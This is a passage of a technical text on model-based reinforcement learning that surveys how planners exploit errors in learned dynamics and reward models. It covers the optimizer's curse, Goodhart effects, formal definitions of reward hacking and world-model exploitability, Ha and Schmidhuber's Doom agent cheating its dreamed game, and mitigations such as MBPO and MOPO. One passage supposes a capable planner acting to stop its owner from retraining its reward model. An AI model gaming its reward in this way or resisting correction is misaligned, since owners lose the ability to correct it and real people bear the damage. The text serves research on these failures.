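A reward model trained in this way fits only the dynamics model it was trained with. Suppose the cleaning robot's dynamics model can't depict a wet floor and predicts a grey smear wherever the robot has mopped, although the real floor comes out clean. Training on imagined states will teach the reward model to give smears full points, and the robot will plan well. If the engineers then improve the dynamics model so that it predicts a smear only where the mop really leaves one, the old reward model will still give smears full points, and the robot will smear the floor until the engineers retrain the reward model.

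The reward also becomes hard to check. If a designer finds that the reward model gives smeared floors a high reward, she can't tell from this alone whether it is correcting an error in the dynamics or has learned the wrong thing. She would have to compare its predictions with what really happens after the same actions.

Keeping the original reward function avoids both problems and helps prevent some reward tampering, but in Shooter the original function failed.

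Training on imagined states also can't restore information that the dynamics model has lost. Suppose mopping earns 10 points on tiles and −20 on wood, but the dynamics model predicts the same blur for both. If the two floors are equally common, the reward model will learn −5 for the blur, and the robot will stop mopping altogether.

### Reward heads on unrolled latent states

MuZero also trains its reward predictor on imagined states, by replaying stored actions in the model and comparing the predicted rewards with the real ones. Unlike Talvitie's procedure, it also uses the reward errors to train the dynamics. Talvitie notes that low hallucinated reward error doesn't require correct states, and sees this as theoretical support for two 2017 systems, the Predictron and Value Prediction Networks, which adapted their dynamics solely to predict rewards better. But rewards may be too rare to learn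 the dynamics from.

Using stored actions keeps the model and the real game on the same action sequence, but the policy chose those actions based on the real states. Talvitie pointed out in 2016, about a similar method for Atari games, that the model may then not be trained on the actions the policy would choose in imagined states.

Dreamer agents normally train the reward head on latent states that the encoder computes from real images, then apply it to states that the dynamics model predicts without images. *Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that also trains the reward head on predicted states, in an agent based on DreamerV3. The agent rolls the latent model forward for 15 steps from points in its stored experience, using the recorded actions, and the reward head learns to predict the real rewards from the resulting states. As in Talvitie's method,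 this loss changes only the reward head.

On its own, the extra loss had mixed effects in three navigation tasks where the agent searches for targets. It made no clear difference in a small maze. It lowered the average return from 23.4 to 19.0 in a larger maze and raised it from 18.1 to 20.8 in a third environment.

When the reward head also received the target's remembered position, updated as the agent moved in imagination, the return in the larger maze rose from 19.0 to 30.4. The latent state alone may not show whether the agent has reached a target it can no longer see, which leaves the reward head too little to learn from. In the third environment, an outdated position was worse than none. Keeping the position fixed during the rollout lowered the return from 18.5 to 3.4. Li and colleagues always tested the reward head's access to memory together with the extra loss, so their results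 don't show how much memory access would help alone.

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani, 2020) describes a similar problem with value estimates, which it calls the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis. Some agents adjust the value of a real state towards the value of a simulated next state. If that simulated state can't occur, its value may be arbitrary, and the update passes that value on to the real state even when the rewards are correct.

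### Rewards for imagined video

*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of Talvitie's pairing to robot video. Its dataset contains 32,000 pairs, each with an imagined video and a recording of the same actions in a robot simulator. The reward model takes the imagined video, the instruction and the actions, and learns to predict a quality score calculated from what happened in the simulator.

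Kong and colleagues then tested how often the reward model picked the best of five short action sequences. It chose correctly in 33.1% of cases, compared with 30.0% for a model trained without any video and 50.5% for a model trained and tested on recordings of the real outcomes. Imagined video therefore helped only a little and lacked much of the useful information, even though the reward model had trained on the same kind of video.

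The missing information matters most when the imagined video shows a success that would not happen. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a world model generating a successful robot grasp when the real grasp fails. The imagined state looks normal, so a reward model trained on real images will score it as a success. Training on pairs helps only if false successes look different from true ones. If they look the same and six in ten are true, the reward model can do no better than score each of them 0.6. Kong and colleagues therefore train a second network to recognise predictions that the reward model is likely to overrate. Among 310 sequences that the reward model scored above the existing ones, 22.6% of the fifth that the second network ranked riskiest were badly overrated, compared with 1.6% of the fifth it ranked safest.

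Better dynamics can help more than any change to the reward. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), robot policies practised inside learned world models, and a vision-language model scored their attempts. On one group of tasks, practice in the least accurate world model improved the success rate by only 0.8%, while practice in a version trained further on those tasks improved it by 33.4%.

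Pairing also requires somebody to carry out the actions. *DreamTrue* (2026) notes that videos of alternative actions have no real future to compare them with, so it trains its reward model on human labels of visible defects. Other systems judge imagined states with a model trained on real ones. *VLAW* (2026) fine-tunes a vision-language model on real successes and failures, and *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses a classifier trained on demonstrations. *Dream to Remember* does not train a reward model for a second world model, because it considers that world model too inaccurate to improve a policy in.

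Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the reward model's meaning but trust it less when the video looks unreliable. A separate network learns from real recordings to give each imagined clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and the policy receives

(1 − αH) × R

With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, for example, it gets 85% of the predicted reward. In simulated robot tasks, this raised the average success rate to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a simplified version of WoVR. But Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group of tasks, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

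The formula can reduce the reward for a false success, but it can't correct the reward for a malformed explosion, which is zero and stays zero when scaled. It would also be unsafe for a reward function that includes penalties. If the cleaning robot's fall down the stairs carries a penalty of 100 points and the imagined fall is badly blurred, with H = 1, setting α to 0.3 would reduce the penalty to 70.

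## Why planning seeks out the errors

A plan can score high because it is good or because the models overrate it. A planner keeps the highest-scoring plan, so it tends to select overrated plans as well as good ones. The more plans it compares, the larger the errors it can find.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose the cleaning robot compares several plans that are all worth the same. Each plan's score has a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest one usually has a positive error.

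| Plans compared | Average error of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people who take such estimates at face value should expect disappointment. A 2007 correction to the paper's numbers confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. A plan that is far better than the rest will be chosen whatever its error is, so its error averages zero.

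Random errors can also lead to a bad choice. In an example from Murphy, an agent can stop immediately for a reward of 0 or move to a second state with many possible actions. The reward for each action averages −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent has tried ten of them once each, the best will seem to be worth about 1.4, so the agent will usually move to the second state even though stopping is better.

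Selection still helps if the errors are moderate. Suppose the true values of 1,000 plans and the errors in their scores each have a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will then be about 4.6 points above average. About half of this is error, so the plan the robot chooses is about 2.3 points better than average rather than the predicted 4.6.

### Correlated and heavy-tailed errors

These figures assume independent errors, but a planner runs all its plans through the same model from the same starting state. An error that raises every score equally doesn't change which plan is chosen. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the chosen plan's average error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 1,000 plans and ρ = 0.75, it falls from 3.2 to 1.6.

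Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, report a similar benefit in selecting language models and classifiers by their test scores. For the same total number of test items, the winner's score is markedly less optimistic when all the candidates are tested on the same items than when each has its own. But correlation can also increase the worst-case overestimate. For ten candidates with errors of standard deviation 1, their bounds allow an average overestimate of up to 2.12 if the errors are independent, and up to 2.85 if the designer knows only that no two errors are negatively correlated.

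Correlated errors can also mislead the cross-entropy method, which draws new action sequences that resemble the best ones so far. If those sequences scored well because of an error in the model, the new ones will probably benefit from the same error. Running them through the model again won't expose the error, because the model will repeat it.

Very large errors are rare under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Among 1,000 plans, about one will have an error above √1,000 ≈ 32, while the best true value is still only about 3 points above average. The planner will almost always choose a plan with a huge error and a true value close to average, so the robot gains almost nothing from the search.

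*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. When an optimiser selects for ever higher reward, the true utility can stay near its starting level if the reward's errors have heavy tails. If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true utility, the utility can rise without limit. Similar results hold when training penalises the policy for moving away from familiar behaviour. A designer may struggle to tell which case applies to her robot, because the errors that matter most are too rare to show up in a test.

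### Low training error and high regret

Learned models also tend to make larger errors in situations with little data, and optimisation can lead straight to those situations. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example with a single treatment variable between 0 and 1. The best setting is 0.8, which gives an outcome of 100, but the estimated model recommends a setting with a predicted outcome of 90 and a true outcome of 0. The model is accurate on the original data but much less accurate on the choices it leads people to make. Its prediction still looks plausible because it is close to the outcome of the best setting.

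A reward model with a small average error can still mislead a planner. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a cleaning robot's reward model is exactly right in 999 of every 1,000 situations in its training data. In the remaining one, the robot faces a mirror that reflects a clean patch of floor, and the model predicts a reward of 1 instead of 0. The average error is 0.001, but a planner can park the robot in front of the mirror, where the prediction is wrong by 1 at every step.

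More generally, if a plan visits every situation at most C times as often as the training data did, then

average error on the plan ≤ C × average error on the data

In the mirror example, C is 1,000. To guarantee an average error below 0.05 on such a plan, the designer would need an average training error below 0.00005. She usually can't calculate C in advance, since it depends on the plan the robot will choose. If the plan leads to a situation that is missing from the data, C has no limit, and even a perfect training score doesn't guarantee a small error on the plan.

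The chosen plan's *regret* is how much lower its value is than the best plan's. A reward model with low training error can still lead to a plan with high regret.

### Cheating the dreamed game

The classic case of model exploitation comes from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The agent had to dodge monsters' fireballs in a scenario based on the video game Doom. It earned a point for every time step it survived, up to 2,100, and the task counted as solved if it averaged more than 750 points. A neural network learned from recordings of random play to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then improved a small controller entirely inside the network's simulation of the game.

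In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The rule of one point per step was correct, and the agent did survive in the model, so the error was in the model's predictions.

Ha and Schmidhuber also gave the controller access to the model's hidden state, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory as well as see the screen. They then varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's predictions are.

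| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the trained agents scored almost perfectly in the imagined game but slightly worse in the real game than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210. Exploitation of the model's errors only partly explains this gap. At a temperature of 0.1, the imagined monsters did not shoot, no matter what the agent did, so evolution had little basis for selecting one controller over another. More randomness brought the fireballs back and made the model harder to exploit, but too much made the imagined game harder than the real one.

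Later agents such as Dreamer 4 have learned useful behaviour by training inside a learned world model. A planner can therefore do well with an imperfect model, but a high score in the model is poor evidence that its plan will work in the real environment.

### When more capable agents do worse

A wrong reward can cause the same trouble even when the dynamics are right. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with agents that learned directly in simulators. They wrote nine imperfect proxy rewards for four tasks involving traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood glucose and an Atari game. They trained agents of different abilities on these proxies and measured the true reward the agents earned.

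In one traffic task, a self-driving car has to merge onto a highway. The true objective is a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway could keep moving. This raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck.

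The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as agents became more capable. In four of these, it dropped suddenly at a certain network size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning of the drop. Pan and colleagues mainly varied network size, but they found similar effects in individual tasks when they trained agents for longer, let them act more precisely or gave them better observations.

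Pan and colleagues checked the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in four environments, and it was positive in all but the merging task above. A designer who looked only at the correlation would usually have found it reassuring.

The other four cases showed no such decline. In the Atari game, for example, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned them more points. The results also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the glucose task, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, so they did worse on the true reward, although many patients would prefer treatment that was judged by health risk.

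*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that, across a wide range of environments and rewards, optimising an imperfect proxy often improved true performance up to a critical point and then reduced it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a theoretical version of this pattern. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designer specifies the proxy in astronomical detail. An agent with limited enough capabilities can improve on present conditions with a much simpler proxy.

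### Hackable rewards and exploitable models

Two papers ask when a proxy reward or a learned dynamics model can reverse the order of two policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* compares two reward functions in the same environment. Let J₁(π) be the value of a policy π under the first reward and J₂(π) its value under the second. The two rewards are *hackable* if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

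J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π)

Small differences in weights can decide whether a proxy reverses the order of two plans. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, but the proxy gives one point for each. The proxy then doesn't reverse any pair of cleaning plans, although it scores some of them equally. If the kitchen is really worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together. The proxy gives those two plans 1 and 2 points, which reverses their order, so the rewards are hackable.

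*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same definition to dynamics. The reward stays fixed, J₁ is a policy's value under the real dynamics, and J₂ is its value under the learned dynamics. The two sets of dynamics are *exploitable* if J₁ and J₂ rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, the model that slightly overrates mopping ranks it above sweeping, although sweeping works slightly better under the real dynamics.

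Both definitions depend only on how the policies are ranked. A model that doubles every value keeps the ranking the same, so it is unexploitable even though its predictions are badly wrong. An error of a hundredth of a point can still make a model exploitable if it changes which of two policies ranks higher.

### The gradient argument

A policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A small change to these probabilities slightly changes the policy's value, and the *gradient* is the direction in which the value rises fastest. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the gradient of the real value with the gradient of the predicted value.

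Suppose the robot sweeps the kitchen with probability p and mops the hall with probability q. Near its current policy, the real value rises by 10 points per unit of p and doesn't depend on q. The model predicts 9 points per unit of p and 1 per unit of q. The gradients are therefore (10, 0) and (9, 1), only about 6 degrees apart. But if the robot raises p by 0.01 and lowers q by 0.19, then

- the real value changes by 10 × 0.01 = +0.10
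- the predicted value changes by 9 × 0.01 − 1 × 0.19 = −0.10

The new policy is actually better than the old one, but the model ranks it lower, so the model is exploitable. A step like this exists whenever the two gradients point in even slightly different directions at some policy. If they point in opposite directions, any step along either one works.

The only other possibility is that the gradients point in the same direction at every policy where neither is zero. The paper proves that the ranking of policies must then be the same under the real and the learned dynamics. If the robot changes its policy gradually without changing the real value, the predicted value doesn't change either, so policies that tie on one value also tie on the other. Any small step that raises one value also raises the other. Because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its probabilities, this agreement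 extends from a small region to all policies.

The argument applies only to a rich set of policies, meaning one that contains at least one policy and all slight variations of it. Examples are the set of all policies, the set of policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best, and the set of policies that choose one action in each state with at least 99% probability. On such a set, a learned dynamics model is unexploitable only if it ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same value. A model fitted to limited data will almost never rank every policy correctly, and one that gives them all the same value is useless for planning.

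The argument uses only the two value functions, so it also applies to a wrong reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* had already proved the result for rewards, using the fact that doubling a reward function doubles every policy's value. Changing the transition probabilities does not affect values so simply, so the 2026 paper needed a different proof.

### Turning a dynamics error into a reward error

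*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that every case of exploitation corresponds to a case of hacking. Suppose policy A is better than policy B under the real dynamics, but the learned dynamics reverse the order. Then there is a wrong reward that also ranks B above A under the real dynamics. For each state-action pair, this reward is the number of times B visits the pair under the real dynamics minus the number of times A does, with later visits discounted.

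Suppose A spends 6 discounted steps sweeping the kitchen and 4 sweeping the hall, while B spends 3 and 7. The wrong reward for each room is B's steps minus A's, which gives 3 − 6 = −3 per step in the kitchen and 7 − 4 = +3 per step in the hall. Under this reward, A is worth 6 × (−3) + 4 × 3 = −6 and B is worth 3 × (−3) + 7 × 3 = 12. A robot that wrongly prefers B might therefore have a bad dynamics model or a bad reward.

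An error in the reward can't always be reproduced by an error in the dynamics model. Suppose the true reward is one point for every step on which the robot sweeps, and the wrong reward is one point for every step on which it mops. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always sweeping is worth 10 under the true reward and 0 under the wrong one, while always mopping is worth 0 under the true reward and 10 under the wrong one. No dynamics model could reverse the order of these two policies under the true reward, because the points depend only on the robot's actions. Better predictions therefore can't prevent this kind of reward hacking.

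### When the choice of policies is finite

The gradient argument fails if the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, because it then can't make arbitrarily small changes to its policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that, for any true reward and any finite list of policies, some different reward is unhackable without giving every policy the same value. The 2026 paper adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

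The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies are about to swap ranks. At that point they tie, and no pair has reversed yet. For example, if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1, a proxy could give one point each for the attic and bedroom and ignore the kitchen. It scores the kitchen alone the same as doing nothing, but never ranks a worse plan above a better one. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists. To find one, the designer may need to know the order of the policies, which she could not specify in the first place.

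The same guarantee doesn't hold for dynamics. In a version of the paper's counterexample, a robot starts in the kitchen or the hall with equal probability. Sweeping earns a point in the kitchen, and mopping earns a point in the hall. The robot can use the right tool in both rooms, use the wrong tool in both, or always sweep. At γ = 0.9, the first policy is worth 10 and the second 0 under any dynamics. Always sweeping falls in between because it earns the first point only when the robot starts in the kitchen. Every dynamics model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, so no model can change the order without reversing a pair.

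This counterexample is harmless, since the planner would choose the right policy even with a terrible dynamics model. It shows that the guarantee for rewards doesn't extend to dynamics, but it doesn't show that planners with short lists of policies usually go wrong. The paper leaves open which tasks and lists allow dynamics that are different but still safe.

### The safe horizon

Almost every imperfect dynamics model is exploitable on a rich set of policies, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also examines when the reversals can be large. For a tolerance ε, it calls two dynamics models *ε-exploitable* if the value of π exceeds that of π′ by more than ε under one model, and the value of π′ exceeds that of π by more than ε under the other.

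Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learned dynamics put at most a share δ of the probability in the wrong place at each step. The model is then guaranteed not to be ε-exploitable if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than the *safe horizon*

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of ε = 1 and a dynamics error of δ = 0.01, this is

H = [2 + √(0 + 400)] / 2 = 11

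An effective horizon of 11 corresponds to γ ≈ 0.909. The largest possible value is also 11, so the tolerance is about 9% of that maximum.

The formula comes from the tight version of the simulation lemma. At this horizon, the model's estimate for any one policy can be off by at most 11 − 11/1.1 = 1 point. The model therefore cannot rate one policy more than 1 point above another that is actually better by more than 1 point, because at least one of the two estimates would have to be off by more than 1 point.

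With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Dynamics error δ | Safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires dynamics a hundred times as accurate. At DreamerV3's effective horizon of about 333 steps, δ would have to be below about 0.00001. A designer who accepts larger reversals can plan further. At δ = 0.01, raising the tolerance from 1 to 5 extends the safe horizon from 11 to about 25 steps.

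If we know only the size of a model's error, we can't be sure that any longer horizon is safe. Suppose a robot earns a point at every step until it breaks down. In reality, sweeping never breaks it and mopping has a 1% chance of breaking it at each step, but the model swaps these risks. At an effective horizon of 11, always sweeping is worth 11 but the model predicts 10, and always mopping is worth 10 but the model predicts 11. With any longer horizon, both predictions are off by more than 1.

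Most errors are less damaging than this. The paper compares the guarantee with the actual reversals in a three-state environment at γ = 0.9. In one exploitable pair, δ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, although the theorem allowed up to 8.79. In another, δ was lower (0.64) but the largest reversal was greater (4.35). In a third pair, δ was 0.14 and the two models ranked the policies in the same order.

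The formula is also of little use for models that predict a single next image. One wrong pixel makes δ equal to 1, which limits the safe horizon to only 2 steps at a tolerance of 1. The theorem assumes that the reward is correct, so it does not cover the errors of a reward model that overrates the mirror.

### Whether the planner finds the reversal

Hackability and exploitability require only that the ranking of some pair of policies reverses. The reversal may be small, and a planner may never find it. In the gradient example, the reversed policies differ by only a tenth of a point. A planner that followed the model's gradient would also move in a different direction, mainly by sweeping the kitchen more often. A small step in that direction would gain more than 99% of the largest real improvement possible for a step of that size.

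Once the robot always sweeps the kitchen, it can raise the predicted value only by mopping the hall more often. If mopping actually damages the wooden floor slightly, further optimisation lowers the real value. This is one way that optimising a proxy can first improve performance and then reduce it. The designer therefore can't conclude from the early improvement that more optimisation is safe.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes its own definition as arguably too strict, because it counts complicated behaviour that would score badly on the proxy but be very good in reality, even though a planner would be unlikely to find that behaviour. The paper's example is an agent that happens to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The paper also notes that, up to 2022, reward hacking could usually be avoided in practice with some care. It still recommends testing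 a policy before using it, because a learned reward is almost certainly hackable.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a narrower definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts for part of its analysis. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the robot's current behaviour. It counts as hackable only if the best policy under the proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy. A proxy that makes the robot clean better than before, but a little less well than it could, doesn't count. This definition is closer to what the owner worries about, but it considers only the best policy under the proxy, which a real planner may never find.

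### Plans that nobody has tried

If people keep comparing clips of an agent's latest behaviour, retraining the reward model on those comparisons can correct errors that the policy has exploited. This works if the agent discovers exploits by trying them and each trial does little damage.

A planner with a good world model can find a plan that exploits an error in the reward before the robot has tried it. Suppose a robot uses a reward model because having a person judge every step is impractical. Suppose also that the human judgements are perfect, that the robot maximises the predicted reward, and that the reward model is wrong only in situations unlike its training data. The planner may still find a new plan that leads to such a situation, and the robot may carry it out successfully the first time. If the plan starts a fire, the owner's low rating will improve the reward model only after the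 fire has damaged the house.

A capable planner might also predict that its owner will retrain the reward model. If the current reward model gives the plan a high score, it may also give a high score to preventing the owner from interfering. Retraining then fails to stop even damage that the owner could otherwise have halted partway through.

An image classifier's highest-scoring inputs can be strange. If a program adjusts an image to maximize an early classifier's score for "dog", the result doesn't look like a normal photograph of a dog. A planner can't choose pixels freely, since it has to find actions that lead to a state. But a model of a house allows many more states than any training set contains, and the reward function may score some of them higher than a clean floor.

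One possible reply is that reward models may become more reliable. They would have to be reliable in every state the planner can reach, which is much harder than resisting small changes to familiar images. But people can often judge unfamiliar situations sensibly, so this is possible in principle. Another reply is that the highest-scoring state might be slightly odd but still good. Whether it is acceptable depends on how far it is from what the owner wants, and in which respects.

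The reward model could score the robot's actions as well as their results, and penalise plans in which the robot searches for weaknesses in the reward model. It would then have to distinguish such a search from ordinary planning, which also looks for actions with high predicted reward. A planner might find a plan that involves such a search but that the reward model fails to recognise as one.

Detecting unfamiliar situations should be easier than scoring them correctly, so the designer could penalise every outcome unlike the training data. The detector would then also need to be robust to the planner's search. The penalty would also discourage good outcomes that happen to be new, and a powerful agent might try to keep the world from changing.

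Using several reward models, or a range of possible rewards, has similar limits. Averaging them doesn't remove an error they all share. Planning for the lowest reward that any of them gives makes the robot avoid anything they disagree on, including good results. The designer could instead keep the robot close to familiar behaviour, but even familiar actions may combine into a harmful plan. If she allows only a few approved sequences of actions, the robot may be safe but not very useful.

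The owner could also judge imagined plans before they are carried out, as in ReQueST, if the imagined video shows the harm. During training, the designer could use people's judgments of some outcomes as the reward, without a reward model. But a planner compares hundreds of plans before each action, too many for an owner to judge.

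## Ways to limit the damage

An owner can't judge every plan, so designers usually restrict the planner or correct its models. Most of their methods address errors in the dynamics, which are easier to detect than errors in the reward.

### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced MBPO, the background-planning method with short rollouts, in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). The agent acts in the real environment and stores every step. An ensemble of neural networks, each trained on a different sample of these steps, learns to predict the next state and the reward. MBPO then picks stored states at random and rolls the current policy forward k steps from each, using a randomly chosen network for each prediction. A model-free algorithm trains the policy on these imagined steps. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practical versions often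 use 5 to 20 imagined steps for every real one, and the real steps limit the influence of the model's errors.

Every rollout starts in a situation that really occurred, so errors have only k steps to accumulate, however long the task is. For rewards between 0 and 1, one of Janner and colleagues' bounds on how far the real return can fall below the estimate simplifies to

2 × [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)]

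Here ε_π measures how much the current policy differs from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's prediction error under the current policy. Longer rollouts reduce the ε_π term because they include more of the current policy's behavior, but they increase the ε_m term.

Suppose γ is 0.9, ε_π is 0.05 and ε_m is 0.01. The bound is 10 without rollouts, about 5.1 with 16-step rollouts and 10 again with 50-step rollouts. If ε_m is above 0.05, the bound is lowest when the model isn't used. These bounds are loose, since no policy can be worth more than 10. The paper's earlier bound, which assumes the worst about how the model handles a new policy, is always lowest at zero steps. Janner and colleagues justified using the model by measuring how well it generalised.

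In tests on simulated walking robots, MBPO learned as much in 300,000 steps with a four-legged robot as a leading model-free method did in 3 million. For a one-legged hopper, rollouts worked best when they grew from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. The hopper's predicted returns closely tracked its real ones. Across the tasks, the model tended to underestimate returns, whereas exploitation of its errors would have led to overestimates.

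The policy can still work towards distant rewards, because a value network estimates the rewards after step k. But the robot can't practise a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions if every rollout starts somewhere it has been and ends five steps later. A fixed length also doesn't account for differences in the model's accuracy, which may be better in the kitchen than in the attic. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO to estimate where the model is reliable and adapt the rollouts to match.

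Short rollouts mainly limit dynamics errors. They also reduce reward errors a little, because the predicted states stay closer to the real states the reward model was trained on. They don't help if the reward model is wrong about those real states.

### Lower discount factors

A designer can also shorten the planning horizon by using a lower discount factor than the task's own. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that this can produce better plans when data is scarce, even if computing time is unlimited.

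With a discount factor of γ = 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the dynamics can't affect its choice. As γ approaches 1, almost every policy becomes optimal under some possible dynamics, so errors in the learned dynamics can lead the planner to almost any of them. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a flexible model fits the noise in a small dataset.

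Let γ* be the task's true discount factor and γ the one the planner uses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the planner knows them exactly, its loss is, with probability 1 − p, at most

[1/(1 − γ*) − 1/(1 − γ)] + 2/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAN/p)/(2n))

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of times each action appears in the data for each state, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from limited foresight, which falls as γ rises. The second is the loss from overfitting, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

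Suppose γ* is 0.99, p is 0.05, and there are 10 states and 2 actions, so N is at most 1,024. With 10,000 samples of each action in each state, the bound is lowest at an effective horizon of about 10 steps. With a million samples, it is lowest at about 96 steps. Even with a million samples, the bound is 52 points out of a possible 100, so it explains the trade-off but is too loose to predict the loss.

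Jiang and colleagues also tested 1,000 random environments of this size, again with a true discount factor of 0.99. The planner estimated both rewards and dynamics from 5 to 50 short runs. The best planning discount averaged below about 0.65 and rose with more data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replicated the pattern. A designer can choose the discount by cross-validation, which means planning with a model fitted to one part of the data and scoring the plan with a model fitted to the rest. In the experiments, this method came close to the best fixed discount for every amount of data.

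Lower discount factors therefore help against errors from scarce data in both the dynamics and the reward, but they also make the robot ignore distant consequences. At γ = 0.5 it sweeps when it should fetch the mop, and it would give almost no weight to the damage from a cleaning fluid that ruins the floorboards after a month.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Instead of planning less far ahead, the robot can avoid situations that its model predicts poorly. This matters most in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't correct a mistake by trying it out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every imagined step:

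r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

The function u estimates the error in the predicted next state, measured here as the share of probability the model assigns to the wrong states. As in the simulation lemma, with rewards between 0 and 1, this error can change the value of what follows by at most u/(1 − γ). With λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalty therefore subtracts at least as much as the error could have added. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised return is then never higher than the real return, so a policy that scores well with the penalty must also do well in reality.

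Suppose γ is 0.9, so λ is 9. The robot has swept the kitchen hundreds of times but has rarely mopped it.

| | Sweeping | Mopping |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward per step | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Uncertainty u | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Penalised reward per step | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Value without penalty | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Value with penalty | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The penalty makes the robot sweep instead of mop. If the prediction about mopping was right, the robot earns 2 points less by sweeping. At γ = 0.99, λ rises to 99 and both penalised rewards are negative, so the robot would stay on its charger. The designer could choose a smaller λ, but would then lose the guarantee.

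MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, uses a threshold instead. If u(s, a) exceeds a limit α, the imagined rollout moves to an absorbing state, which it can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. The value of that state is

−κ/(1 − γ)

With α = 0.03 and κ = 1, mopping is worth 0.8 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.2, while sweeping keeps its full value of 6. Yu and colleagues see their softer penalty as an advantage because it lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states. If a robot has to cross an unfamiliar rug for one step, MOPO deducts 0.45 points, while MOReL ends the rollout on the rug.

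MOPO outperformed earlier offline methods on standard benchmarks and on two tasks that required going beyond the recorded behaviour. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots.

The guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the true error everywhere. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate u from the variance that their learned models predict, which can be low where the models are wrong. The proof also takes the reward as given, so the guarantee covers only errors in the dynamics.

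### Uncertainty and danger

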